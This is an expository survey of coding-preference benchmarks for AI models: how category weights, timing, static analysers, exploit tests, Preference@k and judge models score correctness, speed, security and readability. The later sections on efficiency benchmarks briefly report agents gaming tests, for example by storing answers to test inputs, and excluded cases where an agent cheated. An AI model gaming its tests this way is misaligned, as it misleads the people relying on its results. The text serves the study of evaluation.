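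Balancing a benchmark by discarding items also wastes data. Cutting every category of Themis-CodeRewardBench to 289 pairs, the size of the memory category, would discard 84% of the data. The margin of error on AceMath's equal-weight average would be about ±2.4 points, compared with ±1.5 if all the pairs were kept and only the weights changed. Even with reweighting, memory contributes more than half of the remaining variance, though it has only 3% of the pairs. Balancing the sample is easy when new items take little effort to produce, as they did for Weyssow and colleagues, but when items are scarce it is better to keep them all and reweight.

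### Weights for a particular use

Someone with a specific use in mind can replace both averages with their own by giving each preference a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, then multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. A site that runs programming contests might give correctness 80% and speed 20%. AceMath would then score 80.2 and UltraRM 70.4. A company with a public web service might give correctness and security 40% each and divide the rest equally among speed, memory and readability. UltraRM would then lead by 71.5 to 68.0. Both rankings are valid and use the same published scores.

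A team could set the weights by counting how often its programmers ask for each quality, or by estimating what each type of failure has cost it. The OECD handbook describes a method in which each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to those they consider important. It advises against using this method with more than about a dozen indicators, but benchmarks with five categories are well within that limit. *Model validation in machine learning* accepts weighted averages provided researchers report the weights, and the same condition should apply here.

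A balanced benchmark makes reweighting safer. Suppose a team gives efficiency 50%, readability and style 20% each, instruction following 10% and explanation 0%. With the standard deviation of 2 assumed earlier, the margin on CODAL-Bench would be ±0.23, slightly wider than the ±0.18 for equal weights. If 400 of the 500 prompts had been about explanation and 25 about each of the others, the margin would be ±0.46. Benchmark designers can't know what each reader will care about, so an even split is a reasonable hedge. This seems a stronger reason for balance than any claim that the preferences matter equally.

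For small categories, *TasteBench* also tries a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each category's score towards the overall mean. Scores based on few items are less certain, so they move further. This reduces the noise but relies on the categories being broadly similar. If a model is unusually weak in a rare quality, as AceMath is on memory, partial pooling would understate that weakness, which users would need to know about.

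Any weighted average also lets one quality make up for another. Suppose one model scores 9 on four preferences and 2 on the fifth, and a second model scores 7.5 on all five. The first has the higher equal-weight average, 7.6, but if the fifth preference is security, most people would choose the second. Where a serious weakness should count for more, the OECD handbook suggests a geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. The first model then gets 6.7 and the second still gets 7.5. A simpler solution is to set a minimum for each quality that matters and compare only the models that meet every minimum.

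Weyssow and colleagues propose that future metrics combine functional correctness with readability and explanation in a weighted system. This would be useful, but the weights are hard to choose, and they don't suggest any. Whatever the formula, publishing each preference's score and number of items is easy and lets readers apply their own weights. Readers can see the reversal between AceMath and UltraRM only because Paul and colleagues published all five scores. *Why only Micro-F1?* recommends reporting three averages: one weighted by sample size, one weighted equally, and one in between. Readers could then at least see when a ranking depends on the weights, though with only five preferences, the full set of scores is hardly longer.

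### Problems that remain when the numbers are equal

Preferences with equal numbers of items can still differ in difficulty. The low scores for instruction following on CODAL-Bench, for example, may reflect criteria that are harder to satisfy, and don't establish that models are worse at following instructions than at explaining code. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, speed is the weakest category even for Themis-RM-32B. The model may be bad at judging speed, or the two options in each pair may be closer together. Comparing two models on the same preference avoids this problem, because both are scored on the same items and criteria.

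The rating scales may also differ. CODAL-Bench has separate criteria for each preference, so nothing ensures that a 7 for readability is as good as a 7 for efficiency. This affects rankings as well as individual scores. If all models scored between 8.8 and 9.0 for explanation and between 4 and 8 for efficiency, efficiency would affect the order far more, even though each preference has a weight of one fifth. Explanation could only change the order of models that were otherwise nearly tied.

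One remedy is to standardise the scores on each preference before averaging, by subtracting the mean across all the models and dividing by their standard deviation. Every preference then has the same spread. However, a model's score would depend on which other models were compared, and a trivial difference in explanation could count as much as a large one in efficiency.

Overlapping categories also distort the weights. CODAL-Bench scores efficiency and readability under their own headings and again as two of its four criteria for style. If the judge weights all four equally, efficiency and readability each count for 25% of the overall average, 20% under their own headings and 5% under style. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, but warns against diagnosing it from correlations alone. In its example, an index of how ready firms are for electronic business, the share of firms using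 the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet both might still be worth measuring separately. The evidence for CODAL-Bench is more direct, since the wording of the criteria overlaps.

Poor tags reduce the number of prompts that can distinguish between models. Suppose 30 of the 100 efficiency prompts leave no room for improvement, like the program that prints a greeting. If one model is better by a full point on the other 70, the average difference will be only 0.7. Another preference, with better-matched prompts, would show the full point. The benchmark would still have 100 prompts for each preference, but it would be less sensitive to efficiency, and readers couldn't tell this from the published scores. They would have to read the prompts or check how many ever separate a good model from a bad one.

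## Scoring efficiency, security and style with tests and tools

A benchmark can score some coding preferences without a judge model, by running the code or inspecting it with another program. The table lists the usual methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A program, test inputs and a particular machine | Seconds, often with peak memory use | Small differences, which get lost in noise |
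| Instruction count | A program and test inputs | The number of instructions the processor carried out | Time spent waiting for memory, disk or network |
| Static analyser | Source code | Warnings, each with a line number and a type of fault | Faults it has no rule for, and whether an attacker could ever reach the line |
| Exploit test | A running program and a prepared attack | Whether the attack worked | Every other attack |
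| Rule checker | Source code and a set of style rules | A list of violations | Misleading names, useless comments and anything else without a rule |
| Code metric | Source code | A number, such as a count of branches | Whether people find the code hard to follow |

### Time and instruction counts

Users notice running time, but it is hard to measure precisely. The same program takes a different time on each run, partly because other programs are using the processor. Kadam cites an experiment in which times varied by 12% from run to run, while counts of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. If a benchmark times each program only once, a 5% difference between two programs may be just noise.

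Counting instructions removes most of the noise, but the count may not reflect how long users wait. A program that splits its work across eight processor cores may execute more instructions and still finish sooner. Another may execute few instructions but be slow because it spends most of its time waiting for a database.

Both methods also depend on the inputs. A fast search is hard to distinguish from a slow one on a list of ten items. EvalPerf, a benchmark of 121 Python tasks, therefore uses inputs chosen to require a lot of computation. Even so, tests that are too light to show differences in speed seem to be a common problem. Kadam describes a study that reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks, including EvalPerf, 30 times each. Only 6% of the benchmarks' example fast solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions on the supplied tests.

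A running time or instruction count means little on its own, so these benchmarks compare each program with other solutions to the same problem. EffiBench divides a program's running time by that of a reference solution. Mercury reports the percentile the program would reach among human solutions, so the score depends on which solutions people submitted. EvalPerf compares the program's instruction count with those of several reference solutions, grouped from slow to fast.

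### Warnings and attacks

Static analysers take little effort to run because they don't execute the code, so they work on fragments and on programs that nobody has set up a server for. Bandit, an analyser for Python, has a rule against `eval` and would flag the two-line calculator from the first section. It would also flag the same code in a script that only its author will ever run, because it doesn't check where the expression comes from.

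Analysers often disagree with each other. In one comparison that Kadam cites, two widely used analysers checked the same generated programs, and Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of them while CodeQL flagged between 9% and 17%. Analysers also miss many vulnerabilities. CodeQL found only 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand. A benchmark's "share of secure programs" can therefore depend heavily on which analyser its designers chose.

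An exploit test is better evidence. If a test sends the calculator a malicious string and a file disappears, the code is almost certainly vulnerable. However, somebody has to write the attack and get the application running.

Some tests that look like exploit tests only inspect the source text. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) reused tests from an existing collection of vulnerabilities in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, and their security experts found that many had this flaw. A solution could sometimes pass by adding particular comments. The experts rewrote all of these tests to attack the running program. As a check, they also pasted the lines of the official repair into the vulnerable code as comments and required the result to fail.

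### Style rules and complexity

Rule checkers such as Pylint flag problems like unused variables, overlong lines and missing documentation. Most let a team choose which rules apply, so they work well for conventions the team has written down.

Code metrics are meant to measure something more general. The best known, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. The count starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each branch, and tools such as Radon also add 1 for each `and` or `or`. The calculator that uses `eval` scores 1, the lowest possible score. The inner function of the safe calculator scores 5 because it has two `if` statements and two `and`s. The `eval` version does have a simpler structure, but it is dangerous, and a team that rewarded only low complexity would favor it.

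The evidence on whether such numbers track readability is mixed. Kadam cites a study of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics added little information once the researchers controlled for length. But when Kadam rated 440 generated programs by hand for readability and maintainability, programs in which an analyser found fewer maintainability problems generally got higher ratings (rank correlation −0.81). This may hold only while nobody is trying to lower the count. In Kadam's re-evaluation of improvement techniques, repeatedly revising code to satisfy analysers left far fewer warnings than sampling four solutions and keeping the best-ranked one, yet a judge model rated the revised code lower than the sampled code.

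In NoFunEval, a 2024 benchmark, models edit code to meet a stated requirement. Latency and resource use are hard to measure directly because they vary across devices, so the benchmark scores how much the text of the model's edit overlaps with that of a reference edit. For maintainability and security, it runs CodeQL and weights the result by the same kind of overlap. This scoring is repeatable and easy to automate, but a model that finds a different, equally good improvement gets a low score. HumanEval's designers had rejected scoring by resemblance to a reference for much the same reason.

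### How CodePrefBench labels its pairs

CodePrefBench uses tools to build an answer key. It labels the better program in each pair using a different source for each category.

| Category | Pairs | Where the two programs come from | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A human-written reference solution and a model's failed attempt at the same task | Running the tests |
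| Efficiency | 352 | Two of EvalPerf's reference solutions to one task | Number of processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | Vulnerable code and GPT-4o's repair of it | A static analyser |
| Developer preference | 145 | Two solutions by the model DeepSeek-V2 | Agreement among three developers |

For correctness, Liu and colleagues used 542 Python tasks with unusually thorough tests and took at most two wrong programs for each. This gave fewer than the maximum of 1,084 pairs because they had no wrong solutions for some easy tasks. For efficiency, they picked every third solution from EvalPerf's fast-to-slow ranking, which should avoid most near-ties.

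Liu and colleagues built the security pairs from 351 pieces of vulnerable Python in CyberSecEval, an earlier security benchmark. GPT-4o repaired each one, and the researchers reran the analysers to confirm that the warning had gone. GPT-4o also wrote a general instruction for each pair, so that the request would not favour either program. For developer preference, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each task and showed developers the two whose text differed most.

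The correctness and efficiency labels are solid. The security labels are weaker, because they show only that an analyser no longer flags the code. A repair could stop the warning without fixing the weakness, or fix the weakness but break the program, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any test that the repaired code still works. The analyser's reliability is also disputed. CyberSecEval's developers report that 96% of its warnings are right and that it catches 79% of insecure code. But Kadam notes that when other researchers reran it on snippets extracted from 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562. Asking programmers instead might not have given better labels, since the developers Liu and colleagues recruited judged efficiency and security less well than correctness.

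The two programs in a pair also often have different kinds of author. In the correctness category, a human wrote the right answer and a model wrote the wrong one, and in the security category, GPT-4o always wrote the safe version. A model could score above chance by recognising which kind of author wrote each program, without understanding the bug or the vulnerability.

CodePrefBench also tests only how well a model chooses between programs, not how well it writes them. This is a good test for a model that will review code or grade other models, but a high score doesn't show that the model's own programs are fast or safe. Choosing can be much easier, because a model that sees the `eval` calculator next to the longer one can infer that the extra code is there for a reason, while a model writing a calculator from scratch has to account for the malicious visitor without that clue.

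### Counting only solutions that work

Measuring what models write raises another difficulty, because a program can score well on quality by doing nothing. Consider a third calculator.

```python
def calculate(expression):
    return 0
```

It is faster than the other two, no malicious string can harm it, and its cyclomatic complexity is 1. A benchmark that scored speed, security and complexity without checking the answers would rank it first. Real cases can be less obvious, such as when a model speeds up a function by dropping a rare case, or removes a vulnerability by deleting the feature that contained it.

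Yin and colleagues deal with this by extending pass@k to Preference@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions both passes all the tests and has the preferred quality.

```
Preference@k = average over problems of  1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

n is the number of solutions sampled for a problem, c is the number that both pass and meet the preference, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn at random include none that do both. Pass@k uses the same formula with a less strict count, so Preference@k cannot exceed pass@k.

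Suppose a model writes 10 solutions to a problem. Six pass the tests, and three of those six are also faster than a baseline solution. With k = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and the joint score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. With k = 5, pass@5 is 1.0, because only four solutions fail and any draw of five must include at least one that passes. The joint score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The two scores are close at k = 5, although half of the passing solutions are no faster than the baseline. The k = 1 scores are more useful to someone who will take the model's first answer.

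Yin and colleagues apply the formula to four qualities on 500 contest-style problems. Pylint checks for signs of poor structure, Radon measures complexity, the Cirron library counts instructions, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) measures conciseness. For the last three, a solution passes if it beats the one supplied with the problem. A program that uses 1% fewer instructions than the baseline scores the same as one that uses 90% fewer, and cryptic code can score well on conciseness.

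An alternative is to report the share of working solutions that have the quality, which in the example is three out of six. This figure is useful, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. Yin and colleagues report both this share and the joint score for some small models from 2024. Pylint found no problems in 80% of the passing solutions by Llama 3.2 1B and 82% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, so the two models look almost equal. But with five attempts per problem, their joint scores were 1.2% and 18.0%, because the Llama model hardly ever solved a problem.

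A quality score that ignores correctness can also hide differences between strong systems. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on code completion in the same agent software, which lets a model read files, edit them and run programs. Each model passed 66.0% of the security tests, but GPT-5 wrote code that was both secure and correct on 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for Claude. Yin and colleagues' security measure has this weakness because it is a rate on CyberSecEval, measured separately from correctness.

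### How often working code is also secure

Recent security benchmarks mostly report the joint score. The table gives the best result from each of five such benchmarks. The first two rows come from Kadam's tests of thirteen models in October 2026. CWEval is a set of 119 short tasks with tests for both function and security.

| Benchmark | What the model has to write | Best system | Working and secure |
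|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | A short piece of code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% |
| BaxBench | The server side of a web application | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| SecRepoBench | The missing part of a function in a C or C++ project | OpenAI o3 with the agent software OpenHands | 54% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | A function, a file or a larger part of a project | Claude Fable 5 | 25% |
| SusVibes | A feature in a Python project | Gemini 3 Pro with the agent software SWE-agent | 13% |

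SecRepoBench and SusVibes tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their figures are out of date for judging current models. The Last Secure Code Benchmark tested six agents from 2026.

The last three benchmarks have a similar design. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the 186 tasks of SusVibes from changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. For each task, they took the version before the fix, removed the whole feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. To confirm that the security tests detect something the functional tests don't, they required the vulnerable version to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version to pass both.

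One task was to write the function that checks a password in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Django's version deliberately takes about the same time in every case. With the agent's version, an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. An ordinary functional test would not detect this, because the function gives the right answer.

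SecRepoBench has 318 tasks. It uses each project's own functional tests, and its security test is an input known to crash the vulnerable version. If the program doesn't crash, the code counts as secure. This check is easy to run and objective, but it suits memory errors in C and C++ far better than a fault that doesn't cause a crash, like the one in Django.

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for only 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports archives of settings. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used the default settings of a file-reading library, which let an uploaded file create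 arbitrary objects in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. They did worst on exposure of private information, at under 1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that checking the length of a list is part of writing good code, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program. Task size doesn't explain the low scores, since agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one function. When they filled in one function, the surrounding code may have led them back to the original mistake.

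Part of the failure again comes from prompts that don't ask for security. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code and reran four of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25% to 46%, and two others gained 16 to 17 points, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one point. The standard prompt in SusVibes already included a general reminder about security, and telling Claude Sonnet 4 exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its score there only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the older model often could not write secure code even when told what to look for.

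None of these percentages estimates how much AI-written code is secure in general, because every task in the last three benchmarks comes from code where a programmer made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the hardest cases. The benchmarks also have to prevent models from reproducing memorised code. Wu and colleagues' experts found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability. Shen and colleagues renamed a variable in each task and found that word-for-word copying stopped.

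The joint score can also rank models differently from a score for security alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the fewest SusVibes tasks, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 30% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing security on the same tasks is fairer than comparing it on whichever tasks each model solved, since a weak model may solve only the easy ones. But the joint score is more useful to someone who needs a finished feature.

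The gap between working and secure code was still wide in October 2026. Kadam found that the leading models' pass rates on SusVibes tasks were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests. Claude Sonnet 4's earlier gap was 45 points.

### How fast current models' code is

The strongest models have little or no lead in efficiency. In Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of a set of recent contest problems, while gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model, solved 22%. Yet on EvalPerf's efficiency scale, which goes up to 100, Opus scored 78 and gpt-oss scored 79.

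These are short exercises, whereas in newer benchmarks agents have to speed up real software. A common measure compares the agent with a human expert, and *PerfAgent* gives the formula used on two of these benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency.

```
speedup ratio = speedup by the agent / speedup by the human expert
```

If the expert made a program four times as fast and the agent made it three times as fast, the ratio is 0.75. Kadam reports that the leading agents in GSO's original results succeeded on fewer than 5% of its 102 tasks. *PerfAgent* (2026) is a system that shows the agent where a program spends its time. With GPT-5.1, it matched the expert on 39% of the GSO tasks, after its developers excluded cases where the agent had cheated. In SWE-fficiency's original results, agents averaged less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup.

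Cheating is a serious problem for these benchmarks, because an agent can sometimes improve the measured result without improving the software, for example by storing the answers to the test inputs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. It therefore requires hidden correctness tests, repeated speedup measurements, and a review of the agent's steps. No single combination of model and agent software was best across its tasks.

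The reference solutions can also be unreliable. Kadam cites a study that reran the human experts' improvements on four types of machine. The improvements met each benchmark's validity rules every time on 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but on only 39 of GSO's 102. A GSO score may therefore depend partly on the hardware.

Both benchmarks start from an improvement that a human has already found. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) instead gives agents an application and a workload and has them find what is slow, which is closer to a performance engineer's work. It compared 16 agents and found that they differed in the size of the speedups they achieved, but its 32 tasks are a small sample for ranking that many agents.

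### What tools leave out

Tools can't measure how good an explanation is. A program could count the words in it, but that would reward padding. Tools also don't account for context that a human reader would take for granted. In the earlier CODAL-Bench example, the user asked for a ternary search, but scoring by instruction count would favor a binary search.

Tools give repeatable results. An analyser produces the same warnings every time it checks the same program with the same version and settings, so two teams that follow the same procedure should get the same scores. The main exception is timing, which varies between runs, but counting instructions instead largely avoids this problem. Anyone who disagrees with a warning can also look up the rule behind it.

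Repeatability is an advantage, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. CodeQL would miss the same 93 of those 120 Java vulnerabilities on every run. Fixed rules are also easier to exploit, and Kadam describes a case where deleted code received a perfect maintainability score. Still, consistent errors are easier to study and correct than errors that change between runs, and a team that finds a gap can add a rule or a test.

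It usually makes sense to use tools wherever the question has a checkable answer. Kadam recommends starting with analysers and code execution, then using a judge model for aspects of readability that the metrics miss, with people reviewing a sample of the results. On CODAL-Bench, tools could score most of the efficiency category and the parts of style that follow written conventions. The judge would still be needed for explanation, much of readability, and any instruction that has no test.

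## How a judge model grades a response

On CODAL-Bench, a judge model reads one response at a time, compares it with a reference answer, writes a short reason and gives a rating from 1 to 10. Weyssow and colleagues adapted this method, called reference-guided grading, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of judge models for chatbots by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. The tested model's score for a preference is the mean of its 100 ratings.

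### One grading from start to finish

Suppose the benchmark includes the ternary-search instruction, tagged "readability", and the model under test answers with the uncommented function shown earlier. The judge receives a single prompt with six parts:

1. General orders: be impartial, start by comparing the response with the reference, apply the criteria, and give a reason before the rating.
2. The four readability criteria: clarity, conciseness, relevance and comprehensibility.
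3. The output format, with a sample verdict that ends in "2/10".
4. The instruction.
5. The reference answer, which GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo wrote.
6. The response under test.

The judge might reply that the reference has comments explaining each stage while the response has no comments, and give a score of 4. If the tag were "explanation", the prompt would list different criteria but keep the same general instructions.

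The judge model writes its reasons before its rating so that the rating can take them into account. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons written after the rating could only justify it. Weyssow and colleagues expect the written reasons to make the ratings more consistent.

For the training data, the judge had a description of every mark from 1 to 5, such as "minimal comments/documentation" for a 2 in readability. The ten-point prompts keep the criteria but omit these descriptions. They also don't specify what rating to give a response that is exactly as good as the reference, so one judge might give it a 7 and another a 10.

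The reference also serves a different purpose here than in mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues tested it. They asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, this fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

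The reference on CODAL-Bench is a point of comparison for the judge, not an answer key as it would be for a maths problem with one right answer. A program with quite different comments may be just as easy to follow, so a good response could lose marks for differing from the reference. Weyssow and colleagues don't describe any check that the references are correct or well written.

### Why a model reads the code

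Weyssow and colleagues chose a judge model because some of their preferences depend on what words mean. A static analyser can confirm that a line has a comment, but the comment "set low to 0" above `low = 0` would pass this check without adding any information. A judge model can recognise that the comment is useless, that `third` is a better variable name than `t`, or that an explanation's steps are in a confusing order.

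The argument is much weaker for efficiency. The judge doesn't run the code, and its prompt contains no running times, so it has to estimate speed by reading, something the reward models described earlier often did badly.

### One answer, two answers or four

The same research team used a different procedure for its training data, and many other benchmarks use a third.

| Method | What the judge sees | What it returns | Main drawback |
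|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-guided grading, as on CODAL-Bench | One response and a fixed reference | A rating from 1 to 10 | The rating depends on the reference and on how the judge uses the scale |
| Joint rating, as in CodeUltraFeedback | Four responses | Four marks from 1 to 5 | Each mark may depend on the other three responses |
| Pairwise comparison | Two responses | The better one, or a tie | The number of comparisons grows quickly |

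Joint rating suits training data, where the aim is to find the best and worst of four answers to the same instruction. It would be less fair in a benchmark, because a mediocre program might get a 4 beside three bad ones and a 2 beside three good ones. A model's score would then depend partly on which other answers were rated with its own. With a fixed reference, every model is judged against the same answer, including models released years later.

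In a pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. But comparing every pair of ten models on 500 prompts takes 22,500 judgments, while grading each response once takes 5,000. Zheng and colleagues point out this drawback, but they also warn that grading single answers may miss small differences, and that such scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 judge models on generated code, repairs and unit tests, and found pairwise comparison more accurate than scoring each answer separately. The order of the two answers can affect the verdict, a problem covered in a later section. CodeArena reduces the number of judgments by comparing every model with the same opponent, so each model needs only one comparison per prompt.

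### Changing the judge or the reference

Weyssow and colleagues graded the same models with different judges and references. The table gives average scores for the models they did not retrain.

| Model | GPT-3.5 judges, GPT-3.5's answers as reference | GPT-3.5 judges, GPT-4's answers as reference | GPT-4 judges, GPT-4's answers as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.28 | not scored | not scored |
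| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not scored | 7.18 | 7.35 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 6.85 | 6.26 | 6.75 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.70 | 6.07 | 6.32 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 6.49 | 5.84 | 5.36 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 6.34 | 5.58 | 4.83 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.00 | 5.46 | 4.72 |

(GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 here mean the Turbo versions. A model gets no score when its own answers are the reference, because the judge would be comparing a text with itself.)

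Using GPT-4's answers as the reference instead of GPT-3.5's lowers all five scores that can be compared, by 0.54 to 0.76. CodeLlama-13B falls from 6.34 to 5.58 because the judge is now comparing its code with better answers. The drop is fairly even, so the differences between models change little.

Changing the judge affects scores less evenly. With GPT-4's answers as the reference in both cases, switching the judge from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowers CodeLlama-13B's score from 5.58 to 4.83 but raises WizardCoder-33B's from 6.26 to 6.75. The gap between them grows from 0.68 to 1.92.

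Weyssow and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may prefer certain styles of response. Alternatively, GPT-4 may notice more mistakes, and the CodeLlama models may make more of them. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because nobody ran the code.

The models are in the same order in all three columns, apart from the missing entries. This is reassuring, but the models differ widely in ability, and the order changes when the retrained versions of CodeLlama-7B are included.

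A score therefore means little on its own. Suppose a new model scores 6.3 on CODAL-Bench. If GPT-3.5 wrote the references and judged the responses, the model would be slightly behind CodeLlama-13B. If GPT-4 did both, it would be level with DeepSeek-Coder and well ahead of every CodeLlama model in the table. Developers need to report the judge, the source of the references and the exact prompt, and readers should compare a score only with others from the same set-up.

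### When a judge is retired

Even a full description of the set-up doesn't help once the judge model has been shut down. OpenAI runs GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo on its own servers, so other researchers can't keep copies. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a developer guide from July 2026, lists both among the models due to be shut down that year. Two preview versions of GPT-4-Turbo had already stopped working on March 26, according to a user's post about OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*. Switching to a somewhat newer judge may help only briefly, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

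Without the original judge, researchers can't compare a new model's score with the published ones. They can choose a new judge, but then they have to regrade the older models too, at 500 gradings per model. This is easy if someone saved the older models' responses. The references are easier to preserve than the judge because they are ordinary text.

An open-weight judge would avoid the problem because researchers can download and keep it. Weyssow and colleagues propose training a small one on the ratings and reasons in CodeUltraFeedback, mainly to save money and to rely less on closed models. It would probably learn some of GPT-3.5's mistakes, but those mistakes would stay the same over time.

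### Whether the judge notices broken code

A judge that reads code without running it may give a high rating to a program that doesn't work. To test this, Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate solutions to HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. GPT-4 rated solutions that passed the tests clearly higher than those that failed, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups almost the same.

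The prompt for this check, which is not one of CODAL-Bench's five, listed functional correctness, practical usefulness and clarity as the criteria. It may also have included the tests. The description of the prompt's format lists them, but the section for the actual material has a slot for a reference answer instead. All the solutions came from one model, a retrained CodeLlama-7B.

GPT-4's result therefore shows that it can often tell working code from broken code when asked to. It doesn't show that GPT-4 rates broken code lower when asked about readability, or that it should, since a function with a bug can still be clearly written. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 judges comments or style better than GPT-3.5. In a small comparison with human graders, covered in the next section, GPT-3.5's ratings were closer to the humans' ratings.

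GPT-3.5's result is more informative about CODAL-Bench, because a judge that barely notices failures when the prompt is about correctness is unlikely to notice them when the prompt is about something else. This matters most for efficiency, where the criteria require accurate algorithms but a wrong program can easily be fast. The calculator that always returns 0 is too obviously wrong to fool a judge, but a search that skips a rare case might get a high rating for speed.

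### Better at ranking than at scoring

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on programs whose correct scores they already know. Wang, Wang and colleagues created 1,962 such programs for *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (December 2025). They defined a program's score as the amount of work it needs before release.

| Score | State of the program |
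|---|---|
| 5 | Ready for use |
| 4 | Works, but needs small changes to improve its quality |
| 3 | Works, but needs restructuring to improve its quality |
| 2 | Doesn't work, but a small change would fix it |
| 1 | Doesn't work, and needs restructuring |
| 0 | Not worth repairing |

Language models were used to damage good programs according to 45 rules. Replacing clear variable names with single letters, for example, limits a program to a score of 4, and an off-by-one error limits it to a 2. Tests checked whether each damaged program still worked. Programs paired with an unrelated task received a 0. A programmer with 14 years' experience then reviewed every score and left 73% unchanged.

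Wang and colleagues tried three judging methods, each with two models from 2025. ICE-Score uses a single prompt with evaluation steps. CodeJudge has the model list faults before it gives a score. CodeVisionary uses an agent that can run the program, then has several judge models discuss the result. The table leaves out programs whose correct score is 0, which most judges spotted easily. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

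| Method and model | Rank correlation | Agreement on scores | Mean score (correct mean: 2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| CodeJudge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| ICE-Score, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| CodeJudge, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.39 |
| CodeVisionary, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.74 |

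The judges ranked programs moderately well, but their scores were inaccurate, mainly because they were too low. If five programs deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order is perfect but every score is one point too low. A team that accepted only programs with a score of 4 or more would then reject the program that deserves a 4, even though it needs only small changes. Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to look for faults even when there are none.

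The table also shows how much the method affects the score when the model stays the same. On identical programs, DeepSeek-V3.1's mean score was 2.36 with one method and 1.58 with another.

Ranking models doesn't require pairwise comparison, since these rankings come from scores that the judge gave to one program at a time. This suits CODAL-Bench, whose scores are mainly used to compare models. If a judge marks every model half a point too low, the comparison is unaffected, but it becomes unfair if the judge is harsher on some models than on others. One possible explanation for GPT-4's low scores for CodeLlama is that it judges that model more harshly.

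The results on quality are more worrying. Wang and colleagues tested how well the judges could tell programs that were ready for use from those that worked but had quality faults. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored only about 0.05 to 0.15, whereas even ICE-Score reached 0.35 to 0.40 on whether a program worked at all. Simple formulas that measure how closely a program resembles a reference did better on quality, at 0.25 to 0.33, but the comparison is uneven because the formulas had the original good program and the judges did not. CODAL-Bench gives its judge a reference, which may help.

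The judges' scores also varied when Wang and colleagues repeated the grading. Over five runs with Gemini-2.5-Flash, ICE-Score's scores for the same programs agreed closely (an alpha of 0.87), while CodeVisionary's agreed much less (0.52), probably because an agent has more steps that can vary. The overall results barely changed between runs. Similarly, this noise mostly averages out over 500 prompts, but it can change a single rating.

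### Comparing two answers criterion by criterion

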